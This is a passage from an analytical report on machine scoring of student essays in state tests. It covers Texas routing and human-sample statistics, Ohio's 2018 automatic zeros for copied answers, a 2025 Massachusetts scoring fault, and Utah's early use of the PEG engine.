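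That is a fair reading for short responses. People agreed with each other 6 points less often on the flagged answers, so these were harder for everyone. But the engine's agreement fell by 15 points, from slightly better than a second person's to clearly worse.

The evidence for essays is weaker. On flagged essays, agreement between two people fell by 12 points, and the two models' agreement with them fell by 14 and 15. (The agency's text puts the second drop at 19, which does not match its tables.) Model 2 matched its reader on these essays about as often as the two readers matched each other. So the flags mostly pick out essays that are hard for anyone to score, and only to a small extent ones that are especially hard for the engine. Sending a hard essay to two people and, if necessary, an expert still makes sense, but their score is less certain than usual. Two people gave flagged grade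 10 essays the same Conventions score only 48.2% of the time.

Low agreement on flagged answers also leaves open how many mismatches the flags miss. The grade 7 essay allows a rough estimate. The low-confidence stream took about 29% of the essays that were still available after the automatic zeros, random selection and condition codes. The engine matched the human Ideas score on 40.6% of these flagged essays and on 53.8% of the random sample, which should contain the same mix of doubtful and other essays. If x is the agreement on essays without a flag, then:

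0.29 × 40.6% + 0.71 × x = 53.8%

This gives x ≈ 59%. So people would have given a different Ideas score to about 41% (some 95,000) of the 232,000 essays that kept the engine's prediction. Most of the differences would be one point out of six, and about 6% or 7% of these essays would be off by two or more. Some of this disagreement comes from human inconsistency, since a second pair of readers would not always give the same total as the first.

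By the same estimate, the flags selected 29% of the essays and caught about 38% of the Ideas mismatches. That is modestly better than choosing the same number at random, which would have caught 29%. The flags work better on short responses, where they selected about 19% of the available answers and caught roughly 40% of the mismatches.

The agency could replace these estimates with direct measurements, because the random sample includes human scores for answers at every level of confidence. It could report how often the engine was right in each tenth of the confidence scale, but it has published only the overall results for the sample. The low-confidence results also mix answers that the retrained engine flagged with answers that only the field-test version flagged, which probably makes the retrained engine's own flags look less accurate than they are.

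### Where the human readings change scores

Sending low-confidence answers to human scorers changes many more scores on some questions than on others. On the grade 9 one-point question, the engine matched the human score on 95.1% of the flagged answers, slightly above the 94.6% agreement between two people. Scoring those 75,321 answers by hand changed about 3,700 scores. On the grade 10 two-point question, people scored slightly fewer flagged answers, 71,885, but changed about 29,000 scores. A single cut-off for all questions, based on the estimated chance that the engine matches a human scorer, would move human scorers from the grade 9 question to questions like the grade 10 one.

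Human rescoring often moves scores mainly in one direction. On that grade 10 question, people gave 2 points to 51% of flagged answers and the engine gave 2 to 31%, so routing those answers to people raised students' scores on average. On the grade 3 two-point question, the engine scored too high, giving 2 points to 42% of flagged answers, while people gave 2 to 29%.

On essays flagged as doubtful, the engine tends to give fewer scores at the top and bottom of the scale than people do. In grade 10, people gave zero for Ideas to 20% of the flagged essays, and the engine gave zero to 6%. For Conventions, people gave the full four points to 22% and the engine to 5%.

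The way the engine adds its two models' predictions probably contributes to this. Suppose each model gives scores of 0, 1 and 2 for Conventions a one-in-three chance each. Only one combination totals 0 (0 + 0) and only one totals 4 (2 + 2), but three total 2 (0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0), so the engine picks 2. Human scoring therefore matters most for students whose essays get uncertain machine scores but are in fact very weak or very strong.

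### Changes after spring 2024

The largest of the changes the agency proposed in its spring 2024 report would stop the field-test engine from choosing answers for human scoring. Only the retrained engine would assign condition codes and low-confidence flags. This would remove many of the extra readings, but if the retrained engine flags only a tenth of answers, the share sent to people would fall to roughly 20%. To bring it back to 25%, the agency suggested either raising the low-confidence cut-off or enlarging the random sample.

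Raising the cut-off looks like the better choice for students. The random sample already provides about 30,000 to 48,000 human-scored answers per question, and people are more likely to change the score of a low-confidence answer than of one chosen at random. But people could not start on the low-confidence answers until Cambium had retrained the engine, so the change may depend on retraining earlier, as the agency hopes to do.

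The other proposals concern condition codes. Ordinary scorers could replace the experts on essays with unusual scores. Out-of-vocabulary answers might not need a human scorer, since experts gave 97% to 100% of them a zero, depending on the question. The retrained engine flagged about 65,000 of these answers, so the change would save a lot of expert time. But experts gave points to a few hundred of them, and those students would get points only if the engine also gave them.

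It is unclear which of these changes Texas made. In July 2026, the latest automated scoring study listed on the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page was still the one from spring 2024, so the 28.2% human share is more than two years old.

Since December 2025, Texas has also automatically rescored a student's essay when the student's raw score on the reading language arts test is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). The rule comes from a law that replaces STAAR in the 2027–28 school year (Texas Education Agency, *House Bill 8*). The law requires people to do the rescoring from that year, and the agency chose to start early (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*).

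Texas lawmakers worked out the rescoring rule through amendments. A Senate amendment limited rescoring to cases where one more writing point would lift the student to the next performance level, and made rescoring free for schools. An earlier House amendment did not mention performance levels.

Unlike the low-confidence flags, this rule sends people the essays where a small correction is most likely to matter. But it covers only students just below a level. If a level starts at 30 points, a student with 29 gets another reading and can move up if the engine scored the essay too low. A student with 30 gets no second reading and so keeps the level even if the engine scored the essay too high. The rule can therefore increase the number of students who reach a level even if the engine is accurate on average. Texas may reasonably prefer this, since students who fall short can face compulsory extra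 teaching or delayed graduation. For the December 2025 tests, the agency sent each district a comparison of the original and new essay scores, but its list of reports includes no statewide results.

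## Automatic zeros and the Ohio complaints of 2018

A student can get zero on a machine-scored essay in two ways. The engine may predict that a human scorer would give the essay zero under the rubric. Ohio calls this an earned zero. Or a fixed rule may give the essay an automatic zero for being blank, very short or mostly copied, regardless of what the engine would have predicted. The Ohio complaints were mainly about automatic zeros.

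An essay can get a zero even if it is neither empty nor off topic. The Texas Education Agency gives the example of an essay that has a controlling idea but no introduction or conclusion and little development or structure. It can get a zero for Ideas, and the rubric then requires a zero for Conventions as well, however good its spelling. The engine may score such an essay incorrectly, but Texas has some chance of noticing because humans rescore a random sample of essays and those flagged as low-confidence.

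Automatic zeros bypass both checks, so nobody reads these answers unless someone later asks for a rescore. Retraining the engine doesn't affect these zeros, because the rules that assign them don't depend on its models.

### The Texas rules

Texas used six of these rules in spring 2024. The percentages are shares of all essays on the English-language reading language arts tests.

| Rule | An essay gets zero if | Grade 3 | All grades |
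|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blank | it has no characters | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Refusal | it has only words such as "I don't know", or only symbols | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Language | it is over 30 characters long and mostly in Spanish | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Too short | it has eight or fewer words | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Repetition | it is mostly the same text over and over | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Copying | at least 80% of it exactly matches the passage, the question or the directions | 5.4% | 3.9% |
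| Total | | 15.7% | 10.0% |

The rules gave zeros to about 320,000 essays, including some 56,000 in grade 3. The length and copying rules accounted for nearly nine in ten of these zeros. Short responses got automatic zeros far less often, about 1.8% of the time. The copying rule doesn't apply to them, and the length rule applies only to the one-point questions. Those questions ask students to rewrite a sentence or two, so a good answer reuses many of the original words.

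The agency and Cambium chose the thresholds using answers from the 2023 tests and the agency's judgement of what falls below the rubric's minimum. The length rule is easy to defend, since nobody can develop an idea with evidence in eight words. Almost one in ten third-graders wrote practically nothing, and a word count can't show whether they had nothing to say, ran out of time or gave up.

The copying rule is harder to defend because it depends on a proportion. Suppose a student writes 60 words of her own and nothing else. The engine scores the essay. If she adds 240 words from the passage, 80% of the essay is copied and she gets zero, although her own 60 words are still there. (Texas counts characters, but the result would be about the same.)

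A human scorer might treat that second essay differently. Texas's copying code for human scorers is for an answer that "lacks any original writing", which on its face is narrower than 80% copied, though scorers may apply it more broadly. The agency doesn't report how many essays were between 80% and 100% copied, or what scores people would have given them.

Younger students copy more. The rule flagged 5.4% of essays in grade 3 and 6.1% in grade 4, but between 2.9% and 3.6% in every later grade. The Ohio complaints involved the same younger age group.

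### Nearly half of Columbus third-graders

Ohio had used machine scoring for some types of question since 2015 and extended it to essays with the grade 3 English test in autumn 2017. In February 2018 The Columbus Dispatch reported that nearly half of the third-graders in Columbus had received zero for writing, including some with high reading scores.

Many people learned about the machine scoring only because of the zeros. Curmudgucation's *OH* (2018), an education blog post that draws on a Cleveland Plain Dealer report, accuses the state of making the switch without telling anyone.

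Teachers suspected that the copying rule was causing the zeros. Schools often teach children to begin an answer by restating the question, so a child asked how beavers change a river starts with "Beavers change a river by". This keeps young writers on the subject and reminds them to answer every part of the question. In the Ohio Education Association's *This Does Not Compute*, a teacher wrote that third-graders were getting zeros because their answers contained too much of the question's wording.

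Ohio's rules were also stricter than the ones Texas later used. According to the Ohio Department of Education's 2018 notice on zero scores, *Ohio's State Tests*, an answer with fewer than 15 words got zero, and at least 30% of an answer had to be original. In Texas, more than 20% is enough.

The difference is easiest to see in the number of original words a student needs. These figures assume that the rule counts words and treats every restated or quoted word as copied:

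| What the student copies | Original words needed in Ohio | Original words needed in Texas |
|---|---:|---:|
| A 20-word question | 9 | 6 |
| The question and 40 words of evidence | 26 | 16 |

Twenty-six words is only a sentence or two. Most older students would write far more, but many third-graders write very little. A child who restates the question, quotes the passage and adds one short sentence could easily fall below Ohio's limit.

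The second row also shows a conflict with the rubric. In the teacher's account, four of the ten points on a high school essay were for evidence and elaboration, and students were supposed to refer to their sources precisely. She wondered whether the engine would count a quotation as evidence or as copying. Ohio's notice allows "limited" copying but doesn't mention quotation marks. A student who writes plenty about each quotation would be safe, so the risk is greatest for a weak writer who has learned to quote sources but not yet to explain them.

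Mark Shermis, an expert on automated scoring who advised the state, came to a similar view. He told the Ohio legislature's Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018) that most of the copied answers seemed to come from third-graders. He thought their teachers might have taught them to copy the question as a routine.

The copying rule probably doesn't explain every zero in Columbus. In Texas, all six automatic rules together caught about 16% of grade 3 essays in 2024. Ohio's stricter limits would catch more, but many of the Columbus zeros may still have been deserved. Zeros can also rise suddenly for other reasons. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that when zeros rose in the first Texas tests scored by an engine, officials pointed partly to the number of students retaking the exam.

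Columbus schools would have had trouble working out the cause of the zeros, because Ohio did not start showing districts the reason for each zero in its online reports until spring 2018, after the disputed test.

Ohio's grade 3 test has one essay, worth ten points, and the state uses the test result to help decide whether a child moves up to fourth grade, so a zero could matter a good deal. The Ohio Department of Education's *FAQs about Ohio's State Tests*, last updated in 2023, describes a reading subscore that can also qualify a child for promotion if the overall score is too low. Children with high reading scores and a zero for writing were therefore probably not the ones most at risk of being held back. A zero mattered more to a child whose reading score was just too low to qualify, because a few points for writing might have raised the overall score enough for promotion.

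### The state's reply

Paolo DeMaria, Ohio's superintendent of public instruction, defended the change before the State Board of Education. He said machine scoring was becoming more consistent and fair, and would save time and eventually money. He and Brian Roget, a state testing official, told the board that computers fully scored about 75% of the tests.

On 9 March 2018 the Ohio Department of Education also released the autumn grade 3 writing question for teachers to use, with its rubric and examples of scored answers. It added more examples of zero-point answers from the previous spring. The notice on how students can get a zero came out the same month.

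The state's main arguments were that the rules were the same for everyone, that people reviewed a quarter of the answers, and that human rescoring changed hardly any scores.

Equal treatment was an advantage over human scoring, where one scorer might overlook copying that another would punish. But two children who write equally well may still get different results under a uniform rule if only one of their teachers taught restating the question.

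The human review is harder to judge. In its description of the scoring process, the Ohio Department of Education wrote that people also scored 25% of answers throughout the testing period "for verification", but it did not explain how it chose them, whether the human score replaced the engine's, or whether the 25% included automatic zeros. If Ohio set the automatic zeros aside first, as Texas does, the review could not have found a problem with the copying rule. Even if the review included them, human scorers following the same 30% rule would have given the same zeros.

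According to Curmudgucation, the state reported that of a thousand tests sent in for checking, "only one was rescored", which presumably means that only one score changed. The blog objected that the checkers had to follow the same rule as the computer. If so, their agreement with the computer is weak evidence that the scores were right. The teacher at the Ohio Education Association had also heard that human regrading changed few scores, and she wondered whether the state was training people "to grade like computers".

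They were probably right, because one change in a thousand is far too few for ordinary essay scoring. In Texas, two people gave an essay the same score for a trait only about two-thirds of the time. Very weak answers are easier to agree on, but on some Texas questions experts still gave points to as many as 30 in a thousand of the out-of-vocabulary answers.

The Ohio checkers were probably confirming that the answers were too short or too heavily copied, instead of scoring them afresh. If so, the result is good evidence that the computer applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't show whether 30% was a sensible limit for eight-year-olds. Ohio could have tested the limit by giving the copied essays to scorers who didn't know about it and asking them to use only the rubric, but there is no sign that it did.

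### The legislature looks at the research

On 14 March the oversight committee compared the work of Shermis, who was on the department's technical advisory committee, with that of Les Perelman, a retired director of writing at MIT and a longtime critic of machine scoring.

In a 2014 paper, Shermis tested nine scoring engines on eight essay questions. One engine came from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), which ran Ohio's tests at the time. The engines' average scores were close to those of human scorers, and AIR's engine was typical of the nine. But human scorers often agreed with each other more than the engines agreed with them, and after correcting for chance agreement, every engine did worse than the human scorers.

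In a second paper, published in 2015, Shermis wrote that the best essay engines were ready to serve as a second reader on high-stakes tests, pending further studies, and perhaps as the first reader on low-stakes ones. Ohio went further on its third-grade English test, which the committee counted as high-stakes, by making the engine the only reader for most answers. On its old graduation test, the state had two people score every written answer.

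Perelman argued that engines rely too much on length. On one set of essays, word count accounted for as much as 80% of the variation in machine scores and just over 60% in human ones. He had also helped write a program called BABEL, which produced long, meaningless essays that scoring engines rated highly.

The committee accepted that engines don't understand what they score, but it wasn't convinced that the link between length and score was a flaw, because a longer answer often contains more evidence. It also doubted that students were necessarily trying to fool the engine. The Columbus case supports that doubt, because those third-graders seem to have lost points by doing what their teachers had taught them.

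The committee noted that the two researchers' papers didn't report how often people and engines agree that an answer is copied, which was the question that mattered most in Columbus. It added that removing copied answers might make an engine look better, because some are ambiguous and a person and the engine would disagree on them. Texas later left out copied and blank answers when it evaluated its engine. Leaving out blanks makes sense, but a person might have given a partly copied essay some points.

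Shermis also told the committee about two ways to soften the rule. Most companies' software can send copied answers to a person, and some programs can warn students as they write that they have copied too much.

Judging by the Texas figures, it would be affordable to have people score the essays that get automatic zeros for copying. The copying rule gave zeros to about 125,000 Texas essays in spring 2024. If people had read them all, the share of essays that went to people would have risen from 29% to 33%. If people had read only those from grade 3, they would have had about 19,000 more essays to score. The scorers would need instructions to judge the student's own sentences by the rubric, or they would confirm the zeros.

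A warning would need no extra scorers and would help children who restate the question from habit. But it would also give them feedback on their answers during the test, which a state might think unfair unless every student could get the same help.

### A testing expert before the State Board

The State Board also heard from Gregory Cizek, a professor of educational measurement at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who advised Ohio on its tests. Tom Dunn, a school superintendent, criticised the presentation in the Sidney Daily News on 4 June 2018, describing it as an assurance that computer scoring was legitimate.

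Cizek replied in the Sidney Daily News that automated scoring was highly accurate, gave schools useful information quickly and saved taxpayers a lot of money. He thought Dunn's real complaint was about how the state used test results. He argued that differences between students come from their homes and schools, that a test only reveals them, and that changing the scoring method would not make anyone a better writer.

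This is a reasonable defence of earned zeros if the engine predicts them accurately, but it works less well for automatic ones. A zero for copying means that too much of the answer matched the question or the passage. It doesn't show how well the child wrote the rest, so a teacher who responded with more lessons on organising ideas might be addressing the wrong problem. The reason codes that Ohio began showing districts that spring help schools tell automatic zeros from earned ones.

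### Writing for the machine

In spring 2018, a few months after the Columbus report, Ohio extended machine scoring to all its state tests. The department expected results to arrive one to three weeks sooner.

Schools began to adjust their teaching. The Westerville school district, in consultation with the state, produced a guide to preparing students for machine scoring. In it, the district warned that writers could not assume a machine would "know" what they meant. English teachers at Shaker Heights High School wrote in an open letter on 7 September that having to teach students to write for a machine went against everything that had led them to become teachers. Ravitch (2018) reprinted the letter in *Ohio English Teachers Protest Computer-Graded Tests*.

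The letter proposed that teachers score the tests themselves at no extra cost, which seems optimistic. A teacher who commented on the post had scored tests this way at two schools and described weeks of unpaid work on top of a full load, though she still thought the results were better than a machine's.

The association's teacher gave a smaller example of the same pressure. She had caught herself telling a student to avoid a deliberate sentence fragment because the computer would probably mark it down. Ohio hadn't published enough about the engine for her to find out whether it would, so the safe advice was to write more conventionally. This kind of caution affects earned scores as well as automatic zeros, and a better copying rule would not remove it.

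Complaints about earned scores have continued. In *Ohio 8th graders find, fix flaw in state testing essay grading*, Aponte reported on a group at West Clermont Middle School who believed the state's engine gave them low marks because it missed creativity and personality. They spent nine months trying to imitate the engine and building a more lenient scorer, and presented the work to Adam Bird, a state representative. But being more lenient doesn't make a scorer more accurate. To show that the state's engine was wrong, the students would have needed independent human scores for the same essays, and Aponte mentions none.

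### Ohio's rules in 2026

The rules have hardly changed since 2018. The Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026) repeats that at least 30% of an answer must be original and refers readers to the 2018 notice for the other reasons for a zero. The department's January 2026 description of the scoring process has the same steps as the March 2018 version, including the 25% human check and the option for districts to request a rescore. The main difference is that Cambium has replaced AIR as the named contractor.

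In its 2026 guidance, the department also answers the teachers' original question, which was whether students can copy the question to make sure they answer every part. It says limited copying is fine as long as the response meets the 30% rule, and it reports seeing copied answers at every grade level. Teachers can therefore keep the routine but have to make sure that students then write enough of their own text.

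The department also promises that a person will review an answer if the engine doesn't recognise parts of it. This may not help a student who has copied too much, because a computer can easily match an answer against the question and passage. The guidance doesn't specifically offer human review for copied answers.

Ohio has published its copying threshold, which requires students to write at least 30% of an essay in their own words. The notice is dated March 2018, apparently after the test that caused the complaints, and it is unclear whether teachers had the figure the previous autumn. The department still doesn't explain whether it counts words or characters, how long a matching phrase must be, or whether text in quotation marks counts as copied. Without these details, teachers can't work out whether a borderline essay would pass.

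## What the human sample can and cannot detect

Ohio defended its zero scores partly by saying that people also scored a quarter of the answers. How useful such a check is depends on which answers people read, what the state compares, and how large a difference it treats as a problem. Texas has published enough about its random sample, roughly a tenth of all answers, for its check to be assessed in some detail.

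### Daily reports and pauses

During the spring 2024 reading language arts tests, the Texas Education Agency received four monitoring reports every day:

- The routing report gave the number of answers sent to people at random, for a condition code or for low confidence, and the number of human scores that had come back.
- The main performance report compared the engine with people on the random sample.
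- The routing code report gave agreement figures for the different routing streams.
- Another performance report covered the low-confidence answers, where officials expected less agreement.

Both performance reports left out answers with condition codes.

The agency has not published a numerical rule for pausing scoring. It uses the pass marks for approving an engine to identify questions that the engine scores badly, so a standardised mean difference (SMD) beyond 0.15 would presumably get attention. It told The Austin Chronicle only that scoring pauses if an engine "does not sufficiently replicate human scoring". The agency's account of spring 2024 mentions no pause. Cambium retrained every engine and rescored every answer that spring anyway, so a pause would mostly have made the same work happen sooner.

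The daily figures also rested on incomplete data. When Cambium retrained the engines, it could use only 28.8% of the short responses and 17.4% of the essays in the random sample. Pearson's separate estimates partly made up for the missing data. The complete sample is a much better check but is only available late.

### Agreement on the complete sample

Excluding condition codes, the complete sample had 629,485 short responses and 287,827 essays. On short responses, the engine agreed with human scorers slightly more often than two human scorers agreed with each other (87.1% against 84.8%), and all 16 questions passed.

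Two of the questions came close to a limit. On the grade 10 two-point question, the engine's exact agreement was 4.6 percentage points below the human figure, and the limit is 5.25. On the grade 3 two-point question, the engine gave an average of 0.91 points and people gave 0.81, for an SMD of −0.13.

The essay results varied by grade:

| Summed essay score | Exact agreement | Two or more points apart | QWK | SMD |
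|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conventions (0–4) | 54.4–61.1% | 7.0–11.5% | 0.81–0.88 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Ideas (0–6) | 49.3–59.0% | 7.0–12.9% | 0.86–0.92 | −0.07 to 0.02 |

Every essay passed too, but an essay can pass even when people and the engine give full marks at noticeably different rates. For grade 3 Conventions, people gave the full four points to 16% of the sampled essays and the engine gave them to 9%. After human scorers replaced some of the engine's scores, 12% of all third-graders' scored essays had full marks. If people had scored every essay, roughly 12,000 more children would have received full marks.

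### What human scoring would have changed on average

Because the sample is random, its human scores estimate the average that Texas would have reported if people had scored every essay. This table compares that estimate with the final scores, out of ten, leaving out essays with condition codes:

| Grade | Final average | Human average in the sample | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.39 | 3.47 | −0.08 |
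| 4 | 4.43 | 4.30 | +0.13 |
| 5 | 2.98 | 3.00 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 4.09 | 4.21 | −0.12 |
| 7 | 4.64 | 4.50 | +0.14 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 4.84 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 4.43 | 4.39 | +0.04 |
| 10 | 5.22 | 5.02 | +0.20 |

Chance could account for about 0.04 points in either direction, so several of these differences are probably real. They mostly cancel out, though, and the final scores averaged about 0.03 points higher across the eight grades. So there is no sign, among essays the engine scored, that hybrid scoring lowered the statewide average in spring 2024.

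The sample is best suited to this kind of question. It is much less useful to an individual student, because human rescoring corrects only the essays in the sample. Suppose the engine gives 2 points for Ideas to two similar essays that each deserve 4. If only one is in the sample, its writer gets the 4. The other writer keeps the 2 unless the engine flags that essay as doubtful or someone requests a rescore. Retraining may fix a mistake that appears often enough in the sampled answers for the engine to learn from it, but it won't reliably fix a rare one.

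The state also leaves average errors uncorrected if they are within its limits. On the grade 3 two-point question, the sample showed that the final average was still 0.06 points above the human one, which was within the limit. Across 342,123 answers, that comes to about 20,000 more points than people would have given.

### Results by student group

The Texas Education Agency repeated the comparison for seven groups of students. One group was emergent bilingual students (the Texas term for students still learning English), who wrote nearly a quarter of the sampled answers.

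On one-point questions, the engine matched people between 95.4% and 95.8% of the time for every group. The other averages were:

| Group | Two-point questions, exact | Conventions, exact | Ideas, exact | Ideas, QWK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Female | 78.5% | 56.3% | 52.0% | 0.88 |
| Male | 78.6% | 59.5% | 55.7% | 0.89 |
| Black | 78.8% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 0.88 |
| Latino | 78.4% | 58.5% | 55.0% | 0.88 |
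| White | 78.1% | 55.4% | 50.8% | 0.87 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 78.5% | 59.5% | 56.2% | 0.88 |
| Emergent bilingual | 78.4% | 60.0% | 57.3% | 0.87 |

The only failures were on the grade 10 two-point question, where the engine's agreement was 5.5 points below the human figure for male students and 5.8 points below it for emergent bilingual students. Both gaps were just over the limit.

The engine's higher exact agreement on emergent bilingual students' essays doesn't mean it scores them better. These students probably get more zeros, which are easier to agree on, and QWK is no higher for their essays than for any other group's. The agency doesn't publish the spread of scores for each group, so this explanation is hard to confirm.

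The SMD is a better guide to whether the engine favours a group. Emergent bilingual students' average SMDs on essays were −0.01 for Conventions and −0.04 for Ideas, so the engine scored them very slightly higher than people did.

One of the wider differences disadvantaged White students. On grade 9 Conventions, their SMD was 0.13, compared with 0.04 for emergent bilingual students. Converted to points using the spread of scores for all students, the difference is about 0.14 out of four. Grade 3 Conventions had a similar pattern, with White students' SMD at the limit of 0.15. One possible reason is that the engine gave too few top scores on both essays, which would lower average scores most in groups where more students earned top scores.

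These results are fairly reassuring about the groups they cover, but the agency gives no separate figures for students with disabilities or Asian students. According to ESC Region 13, the trial before live scoring also had no separate result for students learning English.

### The essays missing from the comparison

The group results also leave out every essay with a condition code, including all the automatic zeros. The agency doesn't say whether some groups lose more essays this way than others.

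The published sample sizes allow an estimate of how many essays in each group got automatic zeros. The same students answered the two-point questions, and fewer than 2% of those answers got automatic zeros in any grade. If the comparison includes many fewer essays than two-point answers from a group, most of the missing essays must have had automatic zeros.

| Group | Two-point answers | Essays | Shortfall |
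|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White | 80,139 | 75,216 | 6.1% |
| All students | 317,830 | 287,827 | 9.4% |
| Latino | 165,272 | 147,677 | 10.6% |
| Economically disadvantaged | 192,024 | 168,948 | 12.0% |
| Black | 40,634 | 35,398 | 12.9% |
| Emergent bilingual | 76,898 | 65,831 | 14.4% |

Emergent bilingual students seem to get automatic zeros on essays more than twice as often as White students. In grade 9, the shortfall was 20% for emergent bilingual students and 7% for White students.

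Many of these zeros may be right. A student who is still learning English is more likely to write eight words and stop, and a human scorer would probably also give that essay a zero. But such a student may also borrow more of the passage's wording, and the 80% copying rule could then take away points a human scorer would have given. The group comparison cannot separate these cases, so it could show excellent agreement for emergent bilingual students even if the copying rule wrongly lowered their scores.

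If people rescored a few hundred randomly chosen automatic zeros from each group using only the rubric, Texas would have a useful first estimate.

### Testing the engine on its own training answers

Cambium used 181,572 short responses and 50,209 essays from the random sample to retrain and check the engines. The Texas Education Agency then tested those engines on the whole sample, including the answers they had been trained on. Engines usually do better on their training answers than on new ones, so this probably raised the agreement figures.

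For most questions the effect can't matter much, because they passed comfortably. The grade 10 two-point question is different. Cambium used 28.7% of its sample and trained the engine on 85% of that, or about 24% of all the sampled answers. The engine matched people on 79.5% of the whole sample and needed about 78.9% to pass. If it matched them just three percentage points more often on its training answers than on new ones, the figure for new answers would be:

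79.5% − (0.24 × 3) ≈ 78.8%

The question would then have failed narrowly, and it had already failed on the answers that Cambium held back.

Dropping the reused answers would leave at least 22,700 per question, which is plenty. But for short responses, Cambium's data came mostly from answers on which two people agreed, so the remaining answers would be harder than average and might make the engine look worse than it is. It would be better to set aside a random part of the sample before scoring begins and never train on it.

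### Mistakes that people make too

The Texas Education Agency wrote in its 2023 description of the scoring process that daily monitoring keeps scores aligned with the rubrics. However, the monitoring figures compare the engine's scores with human scores, so if people misapply the rubric and the engine learns to do the same, agreement will be high and the sample won't show a problem.

A former Texas scorer, who spoke anonymously to The Austin Chronicle, feared that the engine would mark down students who write in an especially flowery way. He remembered that a fantasy story could get full credit 15 years earlier. If current scorers still reward unusual writing, the sample would reveal the problem, because some essays would have a high human score and a low engine score. If the scorers have become stricter too, the two scores will match, and his complaint will really be about the rubric or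 the training of scorers.

Retraining can hide a change in human standards. Suppose scorers become harsher during testing and give essays half a point less than the field-test scorers would have. The field-test engine still applies the old standard, so its scores look too generous. Cambium then retrains the engine on the new human scores. The gap disappears, but the engine now applies the harsher standard to most of the state's essays.

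Training and supervising scorers gives some protection against this. But the published results don't show how closely the engine's scores match those set by the teachers' committees. Having both the engine and current scorers score a few hundred committee-scored answers to each question, kept out of the engine's training data, would help show which of them had moved away from the committees' scores.

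### How a serious fault can disappear in an average

An engine might score almost every essay well and make a terrible mistake on a few. Suppose that 360,000 students write an essay and a fault takes 3 points for Ideas from 1% of them. That is 3,600 students, each losing half of the available points. If the standard deviation is 2 points and the engine otherwise matches people on average, then:

Change in the average = 1% × 3 = 0.03 points

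SMD = 0.03 ÷ 2 = 0.015

The SMD is a tenth of the alarm level. The fault would have to affect 10% of essays, or 36,000 students, to reach 0.15.

The other measures are not much more sensitive. Exact agreement could fall by at most one percentage point, and QWK might fall from 0.88 to about 0.87, still above the pass mark of 0.70.

A random tenth would contain about 360 of the damaged essays, and people would correct those. With 36,000 sampled essays, chance would usually move the average gap between engine and human scores by only about 0.01 points. The sample is therefore large enough that someone who knew exactly what the gap should have been could see a change of 0.03, but in practice nobody knows that. The SMDs for different essays already ranged from −0.07 to 0.10 in spring 2024, so another 0.015 would look normal.

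The 360 essays would be easier to find if officials listed every sampled essay on which the engine and human totals differed by three points or more, then read the worst cases to see if they had something in common. The agency publishes the share of scores that differ by at least two points, but it doesn't separate a two-point difference from a six-point one. It also doesn't publish a table of engine scores against human scores, where a cluster of engine zeros that people had scored 5 or 6 would stand out.

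The sample is also too small to check individual schools. A campus with 100 seventh-graders would have about nine essays in the sample. The engine and human scorers typically differed by a little under one point on the grade 7 Ideas score, so chance could easily move the average gap for nine essays by half a point. An error of that size could matter to a campus near the boundary between two ratings, but the random sample couldn't reliably show whether it had occurred.

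### The Massachusetts fault of 2025

Massachusetts had a fault of roughly this kind in 2025. The state uses an engine to score essays on its annual tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). According to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the engine gives the first score in grades 3 to 8, and people also score 10% of the essays. In grade 10, the engine and a person both score every essay.

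Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that a "temporary technical issue" had caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The state education department said this affected an average of one or two students per district, but these figures give an average of nearly ten essays per district. The department didn't explain the technical issue further.

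A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell found the problem in mid-July, after noticing that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of them. Two scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. She gave the third essay a 6 out of 7; it had received a 0. The district told the state, whose testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also rechecked the score distributions in randomly selected batches of essays, and said the issue was resolved in early August.

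The fault affected about 0.19% of essays. Even if each had lost six points, the average would have fallen by about 0.011 points. With a standard deviation of 2, the SMD would be less than 0.006, about one twenty-fifth of the level at which Texas would act.

If the affected essays were all in grades 3 to 8 and the state chose its 10% at random, people should have scored about 140 of them. This didn't expose the fault, perhaps because the 140 were lost among thousands of ordinary disagreements or because officials looked only at overall agreement. The fault may also have happened after the human check, for example when a computer system transferred the scores, in which case a larger sample wouldn't have helped.

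Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people score only 10% of essays might not be enough for high-stakes results. Raising the share to 20% would have corrected more essays, since people would have read about 280 of the affected ones, but about 1,120 would still have had the wrong score until someone recognised the pattern. Examining the largest disagreements would probably have been a cheaper way to find it.

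A simple computer check might also have helped, since an essay good enough for 6 out of 7 is unlikely to look like a typical essay that scores zero. Texas has a condition code for very short essays with surprisingly high scores, but its published list has none for long, apparently normal essays with a zero. Such essays could keep their zeros in Texas too, unless the confidence model flagged them or the engine's two models disagreed.

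Massachusetts caught the error before it published official results because it gives schools preliminary scores and time to report problems. Cognia (2025) told schools to check the early results for discrepancies, but its examples were mostly administrative, such as a wrong student number or a missing transfer record. The formal reporting window ran from 6 to 11 August, and Massachusetts DESE warned that it would not review later reports. The Lowell teacher had compared the essays with their scores several weeks before the window closed.

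## Utah and long-running machine scoring

Utah began scoring its state writing test by machine in 2009, fourteen years before Texas. It has had no public dispute comparable to Ohio's, but it seems to have published much less than Texas about how well its scoring engines work.

### Who scored the essays

In 2009 the Utah Legislature replaced the state writing test in grades 6 and 9 with an online one in grades 5 and 8. The testing company Measurement Incorporated scored it with a modernised version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), an engine dating from 1966. According to Measurement Incorporated's *The Engine Driving Automated Essay Scoring*, PEG scored 344,000 Utah essays on six traits between 2009 and 2014. Texas had more grade 7 essays than that in spring 2024.

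People probably gave few, if any, of the final scores in those years. Measurement Incorporated calls PEG "the scoring method" for the Utah test, and a description of PEG posted by Provo City School District (2024) mentions one state, presumably Utah, that used it as the "sole scoring method".

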